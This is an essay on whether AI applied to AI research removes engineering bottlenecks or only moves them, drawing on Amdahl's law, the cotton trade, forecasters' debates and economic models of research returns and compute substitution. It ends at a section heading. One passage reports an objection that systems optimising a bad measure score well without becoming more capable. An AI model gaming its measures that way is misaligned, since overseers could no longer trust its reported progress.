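# Does AI applied to AI research overcome engineering complexity or move the bottleneck elsewhere?

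## What it means to overcome a bottleneck or to move it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of producing new AI systems, from the first idea through code and experiments to a trained and tested model. People did nearly all of this work for most of the field's history, but AI companies now delegate much of it to their own systems. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that, as of November 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) write and run code, repair research infrastructure and conduct experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

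Applying AI to AI research clearly speeds up some of the work. That doesn't necessarily make AI systems improve faster, because research involves several steps and automation speeds them up unequally. A bottleneck is the step or input that limits the whole process at a given time. Automation might keep clearing bottlenecks, or it might clear one and leave researchers waiting just as long at the next.

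### The steps of AI R&D

A research project starts with a question, such as whether a change to the training data would make a model better at mathematics. Someone writes the code to test it, runs the experiment and reads the results. Ideas that survive many such rounds go into a large training run, which produces the new model. The company then evaluates that model before using or selling it. These steps require people's time, computing power ("compute") and waiting in very different proportions.

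For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers to describe their work. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these take little time compared with implementing an idea. All eight said that coding and debugging took a great deal of time, even for senior researchers who manage teams. One had spent at least a month building variants of sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computation language models need by comparing each word with only some of the others.

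Automation came first to the step that took the most time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. A machine learning researcher there said that on well-chosen tasks, AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken a person hours. An employee of a leading AI company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than one person could have built by hand. Both are anecdotes about tasks that suited the tools, and neither gives a figure for a whole project.

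Running experiments takes compute and time. A small test may only require starting a program, but a large one occupies many machines at once, and someone has to watch it for signs of failure. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt at a full task list for AI research. (O*NET is the standard American catalogue of what people in about 1,000 jobs do.) Epoch's list has more than sixty entries, including catching and correcting problems during a run and keeping large clusters of machines in use. If a test needs a week on the available chips, writing its code in an hour instead of a day saves less than a day. Five researchers from leading AI companies similarly said in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) that compute for experiments would probably hold research back even with 900 times as much thinking going into it.

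The large training run is the extreme case. It takes a big block of compute for weeks or months, and extra programmers can do little to shorten it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list training time among the possible limits on AI progress for this reason. A company can't always avoid large runs by testing on small models first. One of Owen's interviewees pointed to training methods that had never worked on small models but turned out to work on big ones.

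Reading results and evaluating the finished model depend mostly on judgement, though not all of that judgement is human now. Companies already use language models on a massive scale to grade answers and filter training data, as Toner and colleagues describe. But automation can also add work to this step. Another of Owen's interviewees imagined asking an agent to try out a method from a published paper and hearing back that it had failed. Someone would then have to find out whether the method was bad or the agent had made a mistake before the result was useful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect that human work could shift towards checking that AI systems have designed and run experiments correctly.

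### Amdahl's law

There is a simple formula for how much a process gains when only part of it speeds up. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind it in 1967, about computers with several processors, but it holds for any sequence of tasks:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here $p$ is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, $s$ is how many times faster that part becomes, and $S$ is how many times faster the whole becomes. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time and AI makes coding 10 times faster. The other half still takes 0.5 of the original time and coding now takes 0.05, so the project takes 0.55 of the original time and is about 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time at all, the other half would remain, so the project can never become more than 2 times faster.

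After the tenfold improvement, the bottleneck has moved to the untouched half, which accounts for 91% of the remaining time. Making the coding tools another ten times faster, or 100 times faster than the original, would raise the overall speedup only from 1.8 to just under 2. Doubling the speed of the other half instead would help more, raising it from 1.8 to 3.3.

The ceiling depends on $p$, and researchers disagree about $p$ even for their own jobs. Owen asked interviewees what would follow if an AI could carry out a well-defined experiment from start to finish, namely swapping sparse attention into an existing model and measuring the effect. One replied that this would automate 60% of their time, which puts the ceiling at 2.5 times. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. Saving three days out of ninety, for example, gives a ceiling of about 1.03 times.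 Both were talking about their own working hours, so a project that also waits on compute would gain less.

The formula has two assumptions that may not hold for AI research. One is that $p$ is constant. Better AI does the same tasks faster, but it also takes on tasks that earlier AI could not do. With $s$ at 10, raising $p$ from 50% to 90% lifts the overall gain from 1.8 to 5.3, and at 99% it reaches 9.2. Some participants in the CSET workshop expected AI to take on more tasks in this way, with the boost to research productivity growing from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. A thousandfold boost would require automation to leave less than 0.1% of the original work untouched.

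The other assumption is that the amount of work stays the same. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people with a more powerful machine tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Researchers who can get code written with little effort may likewise try ten ideas instead of one. That could help a lot, or very little if the nine extra ideas are poor and use up compute that the good one needed.

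### The cotton trade

Amdahl's law describes a process at one moment. The British cotton industry of the eighteenth century shows more clearly what happens over decades, as people respond to each new bottleneck.

In 1733 John Kay patented the flying shuttle, which let a weaver send the thread across the loom much faster. Weavers then used yarn faster than spinners could make it, and yarn became scarce. Over the following decades, inventors responded with machines that spun many threads at once. These machines created shortages in the steps before and after spinning. Weavers now had more yarn than they could handle, and *The Direction of Technological Change* (Rosenberg, 1969) recounts how this shortage of weaving capacity finally led to Edmund Cartwright's power loom. Raw cotton was also scarce, because pulling the seeds out of the fibre by hand was slow. Eli Whitney's cotton gin mechanised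 that work in the 1790s.

In the British cotton trade, the bottleneck moved and the industry still sped up. A visitor to a weaving village around 1750 could have accurately reported that Kay's shuttle had only moved the bottleneck to spinning. Over the following decades the bottleneck moved again, more than once, while Britain's output of cotton cloth grew enormously. Whether an observer noticed the moving bottleneck or the growth depended largely on when they looked, since about fifty years separate Kay's shuttle from Cartwright's loom.

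Rosenberg, an economic historian, argued that imbalances between connected parts of a process direct inventors to particular problems. The desire to cut costs cannot explain why a particular machine appears when it does, because businesses always have that desire. When one part improves faster than another, the part holding it back becomes obvious to everyone involved, and nobody can get the full benefit of the first invention until someone fixes that part. The fix can also go well beyond what the imbalance required. Around 1900, a new steel allowed cutting tools to work at 80 to 100 feet per minute, where about 20 had been the limit for heavy cuts in hard metal. Existing machines could not take the strain, so their makers redesigned them almost completely, and the new machines could do jobs that the old ones could not.

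This is encouraging for anyone who expects AI research to work through its bottlenecks. Rosenberg thought such imbalances produced more invention in industry than in farming, partly because people in a factory who noticed a problem could often solve it, while a farmer had to wait for chemists and geneticists. Engineers at an AI company who are held up by slow code review can likewise build a tool to speed it up. But a fix may not exist. Rosenberg conceded that "historical examples by themselves prove nothing", and mentioned an imbalance that inventors never corrected. Armourers in the sixteenth century kept thickening their plate against firearms until it was too heavy to wear.

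Some programmers already compare their situation with the cotton trade. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, argues that writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, and that AI has reversed this. In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source project, had more than 2,500 proposed changes waiting for a decision. Ronacher accepts that machines can do much of the reviewing too, but argues that the harder constraint is responsibility, because somebody must answer for what the software does and a person cannot answer for code they do not understand. The evidence, which comes from open-source projects and private conversations, shows that a queue can form at review but does not measure how much the queue slows progress.

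### What would count as each outcome

To judge whether AI has overcome a bottleneck or moved it, we need to measure how fast the capabilities of finished AI systems improve, and how that rate changes as the tools for automating research get better. Counting lines of code or experiments cannot settle the question, just as counting weavers' shuttles would not have measured the supply of cloth.

Automation *overcomes complexity* if the rate of progress rises and keeps rising as the automation improves. Bottlenecks may still appear, but they don't last long enough to change the long-term trend.

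Automation *relocates the bottleneck* if one step becomes much faster while the rate of progress rises only a little and then levels off. In that case, better coding agents would produce more code and longer queues for compute or review, but models would improve at nearly the same pace as before. In the example of the half-automated project, the gain rises from 1.8 towards 2 and then levels off.

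In the *mixed case*, each relocation of the bottleneck still leaves a lasting gain. The rate of progress rises, levels off while a new bottleneck holds, and rises again once someone relieves it, as when doubling the speed of the other half of the project raised the gain to 3.3. The cotton trade followed this pattern. A single measurement cannot identify the mixed case, because under any of the three outcomes a research programme might, in a given month, be running 1.8 times faster than before with a queue at one step. Telling the outcomes apart requires a series of measurements long enough to include at least one bottleneck and what came after it.

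Toner and colleagues sort expectations in a related way. In their "Amdahl's law" model, some activities are hard to automate and hold overall progress to a manageable pace. In their "expanding pie" model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI cannot do yet, so people remain central even though progress may be very rapid. This is close to the mixed case. They also describe a "fizzle", in which AI takes over more and more of the research but each round of effort yields too little improvement to sustain the next. On a graph of progress, a fizzle would look like relocation, but removing the delay at any one human step would not fix it, because the cause would be that new improvements had become harder to find.

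### Why the answer matters for forecasts

Much AI forecasting extends past trends, as Epoch AI notes. That works only while the process behind the trend stays roughly the same. AI that speeds up AI research could change the process, since better systems would do more of the research that produces better systems. AISI warns that progress could then outpace the work of measuring what new models can do and making them safe. After an outside assessment found that progress at the AI company Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, within a year. If the doubling is instead a one-time gain that ends at the next bottleneck, progress would be faster than before but would not keep accelerating.

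Experts at the CSET workshop split along these lines, and new evidence may do little to reconcile them. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a deep limit, while those who expected fast progress could see poor software that someone would soon improve. When AI does automate a task, those who expect fast progress count it as a step towards automating the rest. Those who expect slow progress reply that the tasks AI masters first are unusually easy to specify and check, so quick success with them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

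## The argument that complexity will slow self-improvement, and the replies

Both expectations are much older than AI systems that can write code. The mathematician I. J. Good made the case for fast progress in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) connects this passage with the current idea of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same.

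Good's definition guarantees only the first round of improvement. An explosion takes many rounds, and the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Good left this repetition implicit. Repetition isn't enough either, because each round could be harder than the one before. A post on the blog of CITP, Princeton University's centre for technology policy, describes a machine that keeps improving itself without an explosion. Suppose intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with 1,000 units of intelligence would then improve only three times as fast as a machine with 10 units, despite being a hundred times as intelligent. Its intelligence would rise over time in barely more than a straight line. The post's author thinks machine design may well work like this, because chess shows similar diminishing returns, but concedes that nobody can know for sure. An explosion therefore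 remains possible, but Good's claim that it would "unquestionably" happen is not justified.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made the best-known case for slow progress in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. They were answering the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that the twenty-first century would see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the century's first years, and that machines would overtake people by 2045.

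AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that getting this software requires people to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding by 2045 very unlikely because of what they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reprints their observation that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more" because closer study keeps revealing more variation.

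In the same magazine that month, Kurzweil replied that the human genome compresses to roughly 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concern the brain. That is too little information to specify trillions of connections one by one, so the brain must repeat a limited number of patterns. This does limit how complex the brain's design can be, but a short design can still produce something very hard to understand. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered more directly that engineers could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it.

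Engineers have since built powerful AI without understanding the brain or scanning one. They trained large networks on text and other data, and they still cannot fully explain how those networks work. The brake, if it exists, slowed the science of the brain, but AI advanced by a different route. Something similar may still slow the building of AI itself.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks complexity will slow self-improvement. He first applied the complexity brake to language models in April 2025, in the post *State of play of AI progress*, and developed the argument a year later in *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but expects progress to look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

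According to Lambert, a runaway loop must meet three conditions. It must be closed, so that models can keep producing better models; it must amplify itself, with each model bringing bigger improvements than the last; and it must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert describes three sources of friction, each of which bears mainly on a different condition, though the essay doesn't pair them one by one.

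Amplification is weaker because the research that agents can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test text, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge of post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Getting that last bit without making the model worse at something else is especially hard. A model could therefore become much better at tuning single numbers but hardly better at building its successor. Lambert saw a precedent as a doctoral student between 2017 and 2022, when a field called AutoML promised to automate the search for model designs but never changed Lambert's job.

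The self-improvement loop loses efficiency when too many agents work in parallel. Agents running similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, and they need people to supervise them. One researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day to hand out. Lambert expects AI managers to run into this limit too.

People also keep AI self-improvement from running without them, because they decide who gets computing power. Companies are unlikely to let agents use billions of dollars' worth of it as they like. Lambert thinks this slows improvement only slightly, but that better models will never remove the constraint.

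Lambert argued in the 2025 essay that research is too messy for AI systems to take over by optimising narrow targets. The best reply came from a reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely, and who said that forecasts of very fast progress already allow for this. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, fully automated coding makes AI research about five times faster, though the reader expected more like three. Research becomes 25 times faster only once AI matches the best human researchers at the whole job, including its messy parts. If AI does reach that level, the narrowness Lambert describes will only have delayed the explosion. Lambert therefore needs to explain why AI would stay bad at messy research, but the essay's evidence is mostly about what agents could do in early 2026. Another reader asked Lambert in a comment on Interconnects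 whether the friction was "just today's bottleneck" or fixed.

Part of the engineering bottleneck has already eased. In September, *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) described leading AI companies running thousands of agents at once "fairly productively", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that few people could keep 300 agents busy. By October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Lambert agreed that models would be superhuman at engineering large chip clusters within a few years. Lambert expected that experiments would become far easier and that good ideas could become much more valuable than good execution, but that models would not become "dramatically different in nature". This is a forecast that the bottleneck will move from engineering to ideas.

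### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

The futurist Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simplest kind of loop, a strength of 1 means that each improvement leads to another of the same size. At a fifth of that strength, a first improvement of 10% would lead to a second of 2% and a third of 0.4%. AI would keep improving itself, but the total improvement would never exceed 12.5%.

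Naam relies partly on records from AI companies and summarises the findings in a second post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026). OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher as before, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, each tenfold rise in token use produced about 25% more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than expected from coding benchmarks. Anthropic reported that more powerful AI had been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If so, some of the extra ability is going into keeping up with problems that are getting harder.

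In the second post, Naam also looks at large groups of agents and finds that adding agents often solves a problem sooner but does much less to make harder problems solvable. This matters because the simplest model of an explosion depends on better algorithms letting a company run ever more automated researchers at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the concern that past growth rates may be a poor guide if the number of researchers rises much faster than it ever has.

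The token figures are weaker evidence than they look, because agents might use the extra tokens to choose better experiments or analyse them more carefully, neither of which would raise the number of experiments. A shortage of chips could also limit that number while the quality of the experiments improved. Naam admits that the estimate could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

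Another of Naam's arguments, as summarised by Smith (2026) in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, was that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up. Less than six weeks later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the outside assessment that found progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Salvaggio objects that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Even if METR is right, Naam's main estimate could still be correct, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can provide a large boost that later fades. But Eth and Davidson made a similar comparison and reached the opposite result. They find that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which in their model makes the loop strong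 enough to accelerate.

### Patel's change of mind

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a popular podcast, had argued for a year and a half that AI models were much less useful at work than they seemed because they lacked basic learning abilities. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. But on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then the best human experts in every field by 2030.

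Mathematics was an important reason. In 2023 Patel had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models that knew so much never connected ideas from different fields to discover something. By the autumn of 2026, AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel quotes Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities.

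Patel then argues that AI research should suit these systems even better. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is worth most when it leads to new concepts. An AI company mainly wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone can explain why. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier because they already had important parts of it. A system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner.

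This example benefits from hindsight. In 2015 nobody knew which of many combinations would be worth the trouble, and testing them would have taken computing power. Software can check a formal proof with little computation, but researchers may have to try a new training method at large scale before they know whether it works.

Cindy Wu objected to the essay, arguing that most of the work in AI research lies in deciding what to measure. A system that optimises a bad measure will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that real advances tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer's inventors wanted better translation,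 but their design turned out to be good at generating images too.

Patel and Lambert agree that agents will get better at predicting unseen text. Patel calls this the basis of progress in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, but Lambert doubts that further gains will reliably make models more useful to people. The video game test would be harder to dismiss, but it can be run only on a trained model, so each attempt takes time and chips.

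Lambert and Patel also disagree about data. Lambert wrote in *State of play of AI progress* that AI would not find data easy to improve. Patel paid for a study of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data contributed more to progress in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without help from experts in other subjects, so Patel expects AI agents to be able to do it too. The study makes it more plausible that agents could take over this part of research, but it doesn't measure how much further data can be improved.

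### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Two weeks after the essay, Patel hosted *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a discussion between Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Erdil gives the slower forecast. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own software with a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data.

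Erdil accepts that such a loop could start but doubts that it would run far enough to, for example, pack ten years of progress into six months. That would require many successive tenfold improvements before the loop stopped. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too thin to give this a high probability, and puts the chance at 10–20% over the next three years.

To Kokotajlo, AI companies seem close to automating the whole research process, and he puts the chance that they will do so in 2027 slightly above 50%. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a lot. Today's weaknesses, such as the huge amount of data that models need in order to learn, would disappear fairly quickly in his view because automated researchers would work on them. This argument has the same gap as the similar reply to Lambert. Automated researchers would certainly work on these weaknesses, but Kokotajlo's confidence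 depends on their solving them quickly with the chips available.

The two were closer than Patel had expected, and both thought a serious plan was needed even at Erdil's odds. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and a colleague expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. Erdil's median date for full automation, a similar but not identical milestone, is now 2040.

### Whether difficulty or ability grows faster

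Allen, Lambert and Naam all give reasons to think that AI research becomes harder as it advances. They may well be right, but that alone doesn't slow progress. The speed of progress depends roughly on the ability to do research divided by the difficulty of the next improvement, so it falls only if difficulty grows faster than ability. If difficulty triples while ability grows sixfold, progress doubles in speed. Lambert writes that leading language models are incredibly complex to build and getting more so, yet they have improved quickly for years, with the help of more computing power and better tools.

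Naam once worked through an example that shows how much depends on the relation between the two. Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, because the square root of 2 is about 1.4. That successor could manage only a 19% improvement, and later gains would keep shrinking:

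$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \cdots = 2$$

If design difficulty grew with the square of intelligence, the AI's intelligence would double in total and then stop growing. If difficulty grew only in proportion to intelligence, each AI could design a successor twice as intelligent as itself, without end. The outcome depends on which rule holds, and Naam offered the square only as an analogy. Even the square rule can give different results. The writer Gwern quotes another version of the passage, in which the first AI's successor is only 70% as intelligent as the first AI.

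Fred Brooks, a software engineer, distinguished the difficulty inherent in a problem from the difficulty caused by poor tools. AI could remove much of the difficulty caused by tools but leave the inherent difficulty.

People who expect an explosion have to assume that AI's gains on well-defined tasks will carry over to the rest of research, and that the feedback loop will stay strong for long enough to produce one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that feedback loops always meet a limit eventually. Smartphone sales, for instance, soared in the early 2010s until the market was saturated. This is a fair warning, but the limit for AI might be far above human ability, just as an invasive species may stop spreading only after it has covered all the territory it can reach.

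They also tend to leave out how long each round takes. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if the time per round rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs now take weeks or months. If each generation took three months, however clever its designers were, and was twice as capable as the last, AI would become 16 times as capable every year. This growth would be extraordinarily fast, but it would be exponential, with no mathematical singularity.

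## Economic models of automated AI research

Economists have a standard equation, which Charles Jones published in 1995, for how rising difficulty and growing ability together affect the pace of research. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Researchers who study AI have applied it to a thought experiment in which a company automates all of its AI research but gets no new chips, so it can improve only its software, meaning its algorithms, data and methods. They ask whether progress would then speed up, hold steady or fade.

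The basic equation covers only the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Later models add a shortage of computing power for experiments and a limit on how much research can happen at the same time.

### Rising difficulty

Let $A$ stand for the level of the company's software. If $A$ doubles, the company can get the same results with half the computing power. Let $R$ stand for research effort, and $c$ for a constant. The equation is

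$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of the software, such as 10% a month. The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) measures how strongly the growth rate responds to research effort. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort makes the growth rate only 1.4 times as high, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and research effort stays the same, each doubling of the software cuts the growth rate by about 30%.

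While people do the research, $R$ depends on how many of them the company hires. Under full automation it depends on the software, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers on the same chips. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises over time if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. Economists usually express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

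$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if $r$ is below 1.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and the first doubling after full automation takes six months. If $r$ is 1.5, then $\lambda$ is 0.75 and each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before, so the first three take 6, 5.0 and 4.2 months. If $r$ is 0.7, then $\lambda$ is 0.35 and each doubling takes 11% longer than the one before, so the first three take 6, 6.7 and 7.4 months. The software becomes eight times as good after about 15 months when $r$ is 1.5 and 20 months when $r$ is 0.7. An observer with noisy data could easily confuse the two cases at this stage. The difference is obvious by the tenth doubling, which takes less than six weeks when $r$ is 1.5 and about 15 months when $r$ is 0.7.

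If $r$ stayed at 1.5 forever, the software would become infinitely good after 38 months. This can't happen, so $r$ must eventually fall as the software approaches physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that those limits lie 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the first fully automated system. Nobody has measured them, but even the low end of that range would allow a millionfold improvement.

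The value of $r$ determines whether progress accelerates, but not how quickly. Eth and Davidson also work through $r = 0.7$ with $\lambda = 1$, and each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, instead of 11% longer.

### Estimates of r

Past data can reveal $r$ without separate measurements of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. If software has improved at a steady rate, then growing research effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty. In the equation, this means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of effort equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of software. It follows that

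$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of software and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort. If software doubles twice in the time that research effort doubles once, $r$ is 2.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind from several fields. The central estimate was 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They raised their overall guess to between 1 and 4 because these figures leave out new abilities and improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had ever more computing power and the company in the thought experiment would not. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement, and each is large enough to move an estimate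 from one side of 1 to the other.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, produced newer estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and took the pace of software progress from earlier studies. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that these central estimates fall between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the ranges for the other two fields start below 1, at 0.73 and 0.38.

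Counting a field's papers misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software progress was steady, because they had only an average rate for each field, not a year-by-year record.

They therefore tried another approach, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and software efficiency roughly tripled. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, $r$ is about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use similar figures and settle on exactly 1. Estimates of $r$ for language models are therefore about 1 when based on a company's resources and about 1.9 when based on a field's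 papers. The company figures are closer to what an AI developer uses, but they leave out the academic research it borrows.

Chan and colleagues calculate that, under the higher estimates, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Averaged over the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. The calculation starts from a doubling every 4.5 months.

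The value of $\lambda$ in this calculation is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, even though some of them would probably duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic, but hope that the ratio $r$ is more reliable than either exponent. If $r$ stays the same but $\lambda$ falls to 1, the tenfold speedup takes about 23 months instead of 17. That is still very fast, so the result depends much more on whether $r$ is above 1 once the number of chips stops growing.

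### Computing power for experiments

So far research effort has meant researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. Economists often combine two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

$$R = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour, whether human or automated, and $\alpha$ is the weight on compute. The parameter $\rho$ determines how easily one input can replace the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma = 1/(1-\rho)$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, the scarce input limits output however much of the other is added.

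To find the ceiling, give the two inputs equal weight, start both at 1 and then add unlimited labour without any more compute. If $\rho$ is negative, the labour term shrinks to zero and leaves

$$R_{\max} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is −1, research effort can at most double, the same limit that Amdahl's law gives for a half-automated project, but when $\rho$ is −0.25, it can rise up to 16-fold.

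| $\rho$ | $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.25 | 0.80 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

A thousandfold rise in labour is plausible in this setting. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of between 2 million and 200 million if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's models.

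Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows once research effort reaches a ceiling, even if $r$ started well above 1. With $\rho$ at 0 there is no ceiling, but the shortage of compute still weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute makes up two thirds of research effort and stays fixed, the relevant value of $r$ is a third of the original. That would lower an $r$ of 1.9 to about 0.6.

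*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates $\sigma$ for AI research using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over this period. Companies that can easily replace people with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. These companies did, and the resulting estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes.

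Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's wage, even as chips became cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments instead of replacing them with people. The estimate of $\sigma$ in this version was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With equal weights on the two inputs, a thousand times the labour would raise research effort about 330-fold under the first estimate and not at all if $\sigma$ is zero.

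Neither estimate is solid. The study has only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, which keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in their data. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. According to a later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The estimate that favours substitution is fragile too. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and a value below 1 no longer favours substitution.

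### Davidson's reply

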